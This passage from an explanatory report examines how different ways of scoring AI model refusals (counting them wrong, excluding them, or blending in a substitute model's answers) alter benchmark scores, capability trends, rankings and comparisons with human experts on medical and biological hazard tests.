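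A reader can sometimes work out whether a blended score could hide a change in the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general-knowledge test, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place. If it got all of those right, Fable 5's own answers would account for 44%, just below Opus 4.8's score. But Fable 5 probably stays ahead, because Opus 4.8 would have needed to get about four-fifths of the substituted questions right to erase the lead, and it got less than half of the whole test right.

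The effect can be even larger when a model refuses mainly the dangerous items. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, tested whether three Claude models could recognise hazardous sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences but only 6.6% of the harmless ones. One scoring method excluded refusals, while another counted them as correct alarms for toxins and false alarms for harmless sequences. The share of toxins the models appeared to catch differed by an order of magnitude between the two methods. *BioFirewall* cautions that counting a refusal as an alarm doesn't show that the model screened the sequence at all.

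### Effects on trends

If each new model refuses more questions than the last, scores that count refusals as wrong can fall while knowledge grows. Suppose one model answers every question and gets 60% right. A second refuses 20% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, and a third refuses 40% and gets 80% of the rest right. Their count-as-wrong scores are 60%, 56% and 48%. If each model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, knowledge rose by 20 points from the first model to the third while the reported score fell by 12.

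On MedQA, with refusals counted as wrong, Opus 4.6 scored 94.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% and Fable 5 scored 79.7%. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute the apparent decline to refusals. A 15-point drop looks suspicious on a medical exam, but on a hazard test it could be mistaken for successful safety training or filtering of the training data.

A fall in refusals can make knowledge appear to grow when refusals count as wrong. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored roughly 47%, 48% and 51% under that convention, which suggests steady growth. With refusals excluded, they scored 56.2%, 57.2% and 53.2%, which suggests that knowledge was flat or slightly lower in the newest model. The differences are small for a test of 96 questions, and GPT-5.5 may have refused less partly because OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for that model.

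Scores can also change between two tests of the same model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026 and later brought it back with an additional cybersecurity filter. *Fable 5 is back*, by the AI data company Mercor, reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. The new filter blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on the test. Someone who saw only the two Fable 5 scores might think the model had become worse at programming.

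Biology scores that include substituted answers can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes the substitute, Claude Opus 5, as less capable in biology than Fable 5. If Anthropic loosens the filter, Fable 5 answers more of the questions itself and the blended score should rise, even though Fable 5's knowledge of biology hasn't changed. The score can also change if Anthropic replaces the substitute with a stronger model.

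SecureBio publishes a dashboard of its test scores that covers more than three years and nine companies, and concludes from it that biological capabilities are still rising. Readers of such a long series need the refusal rate at each point as well as the score. The conclusion is most reliable where refusals stayed low, or where evaluators tested versions of the models that did not refuse.

### Comparisons with human experts

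Evaluators often check whether a model's score beats human experts' scores, but the experts' scores usually leave questions out too. Many of SecureBio's experts answered only questions that suited their field. So did the virologists who averaged 22.1% on VCT, a figure Ho and Berg cite. Reflection AI cites a reference level of 31% for HPCT, slightly above the median score of experts who answered selected questions.

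Suppose an expert answers 20 of the 100 HPCT questions and gets 7 right. The expert's score would usually be reported as 35%, or 7 out of 20. Counting the other 80 questions as wrong would give 7%, a poor measure of the expert's knowledge. An evaluator who counts a model's refusals as wrong and compares the result with the expert's 35% applies that rule only to the model.

The scoring convention can decide whether a model seems to beat the experts. If a model gets 65% of the HPCT questions it answers right, counting refusals as wrong puts its score below the experts' 31% reference level once it refuses more than about 52% of the test. Opus 4 refuses well over that share. Its score is more than twice the reference level when refusals are left out, but less than a third of it when they are counted as wrong.

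Scoring experts and models by the same rule doesn't make their results fully comparable, because people and models leave questions unanswered for different reasons. Suppose an expert skips 30 of 100 questions and gets 35 of the other 70 right. The expert scores 35% if skipped questions count as wrong and 50% if they are excluded. Most people skip what they don't know, so 35% is probably closer to the expert's knowledge of the whole test. For a model with the same results that declines on safety grounds, 50% may be closer. An expert who answers only questions from one speciality probably scores higher than they would on the full test.

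A fairer comparison would have each expert answer every question in an assigned set and would score the model on the same set. If the model refuses some questions, the evaluator can calculate the model's score range for that set and check whether the expert's score falls inside it. With sets as small as 20 questions, the evaluator would have to combine results from many experts before drawing a conclusion.

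### Which score answers which question

In the three-model example, the two opposite rankings of A and B can both be useful. Ordinary users, who ask each question once in the test's format, get more correct answers from B (70%) than from A (51%). Someone who can get past the refusals may learn more from A, if A would answer enough of the refused questions correctly.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable score | What it depends on |
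|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | Accuracy of a version that does not refuse, or the forced-choice score | The version has the same abilities as the released model, or the letter probabilities match its written answers |
| What the model knows, when only a version that refuses is available | Refusal-excluded score, with the refusal rate and the range | The model would do about as well on the questions it refused |
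| How often a user gets the right answer | Count-as-wrong score | The test uses the public product's filters, and users ask in a similar way |
| How often the model declines | Refusal rate | The prompts resemble real requests |
| Whether the model could exceed a threshold | Upper end of the range | The refusal rate is low enough for the range to be narrow |

Chance credit is missing from the table because it suits refusals that come from ignorance, not from safety training.

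*DISCERN* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can work like scientists, separates knowledge from service in this way. It treats a score with refusals set to zero as a measure of deployment, and a score on the answered tasks as a measure of competence on those tasks only. For eight other models, the tasks that Fable 5 refused were not significantly harder than those it answered (p = 0.47). *DISCERN* still does not treat the refusals as random, because finding no significant difference does not show that there is none. Fable 5 refused every task in one easy protein group and answered every task in a much harder genetics group.

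If a service passes refused questions to another model, a blended score is the best measure of what its customers get. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls this a "practical" evaluation, as opposed to a "pure" one of the model alone. It also argues that a score without safeguards describes a version the public can't use. That objection is fair if the reader is choosing a product, but weaker for a hazard test, because some people may get past the safeguards.

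The division is less clear when the prompt tells the model to answer with a letter, because that instruction suppressed almost all refusals in the two models that Epifantsev and colleagues tested. Even if refusals are counted as wrong, the score from such a test is closer to a measure of what the model knows than of what it will help users with.

The order of the three models by refusal rate is A, C, B. This order does not rank them by safety, although Brkic and colleagues note that academic researchers and AI companies have mostly relied on overall refusal rates to describe model safety.

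### When the choice makes little difference

The refusal-excluded score exceeds the count-as-wrong score by the refusal rate times the refusal-excluded score, so the difference is at most the refusal rate. If that rate is well below the margin of error, the gap to the next model, and the distance to any threshold, the evaluator can use either score.

In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health test with 610 conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% of the conversations and Fable 5 refused 0.5%. Leaving these out raised both models' scores, but the scores stayed within the original confidence intervals and the same models remained in the leading group. Refusals were much more common in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which asks AI agents to predict scientific results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the 100 public tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 69%, so the evaluators report the share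 of tasks completed separately from the scores.

A small effect on an average score can hide a large effect on a single subject. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests, from 75.14% to 74.92%, while its GPQA Diamond score fell by almost 38 points. The same could happen within WMDP. A model that refused all 408 chemistry questions and no others would have an overall refusal rate of only 11%. Evaluators therefore need to check refusals for each subject before deciding that the convention doesn't matter.

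Even with many refusals, some rankings hold under every convention. Model X ranks above model Y whatever either would have answered on the refused questions if

C_X/N > (C_Y + R_Y)/N

B meets this condition against C, since 70% is higher than 52.5%. Fable 5 meets it against GPT-5 on MedXpertQA Text, where its lowest possible score of 57.7% is higher than the 54.6% scored by GPT-5, which refused nothing. A narrowly fails it against C, because A's lowest possible score, 51%, is below 52.5%. But C would outscore A only if A got almost all of its 400 refused questions wrong and C got at least 36 of its 50 right. A would get about 100 right by guessing, so an evaluator can safely rank A above C as well.
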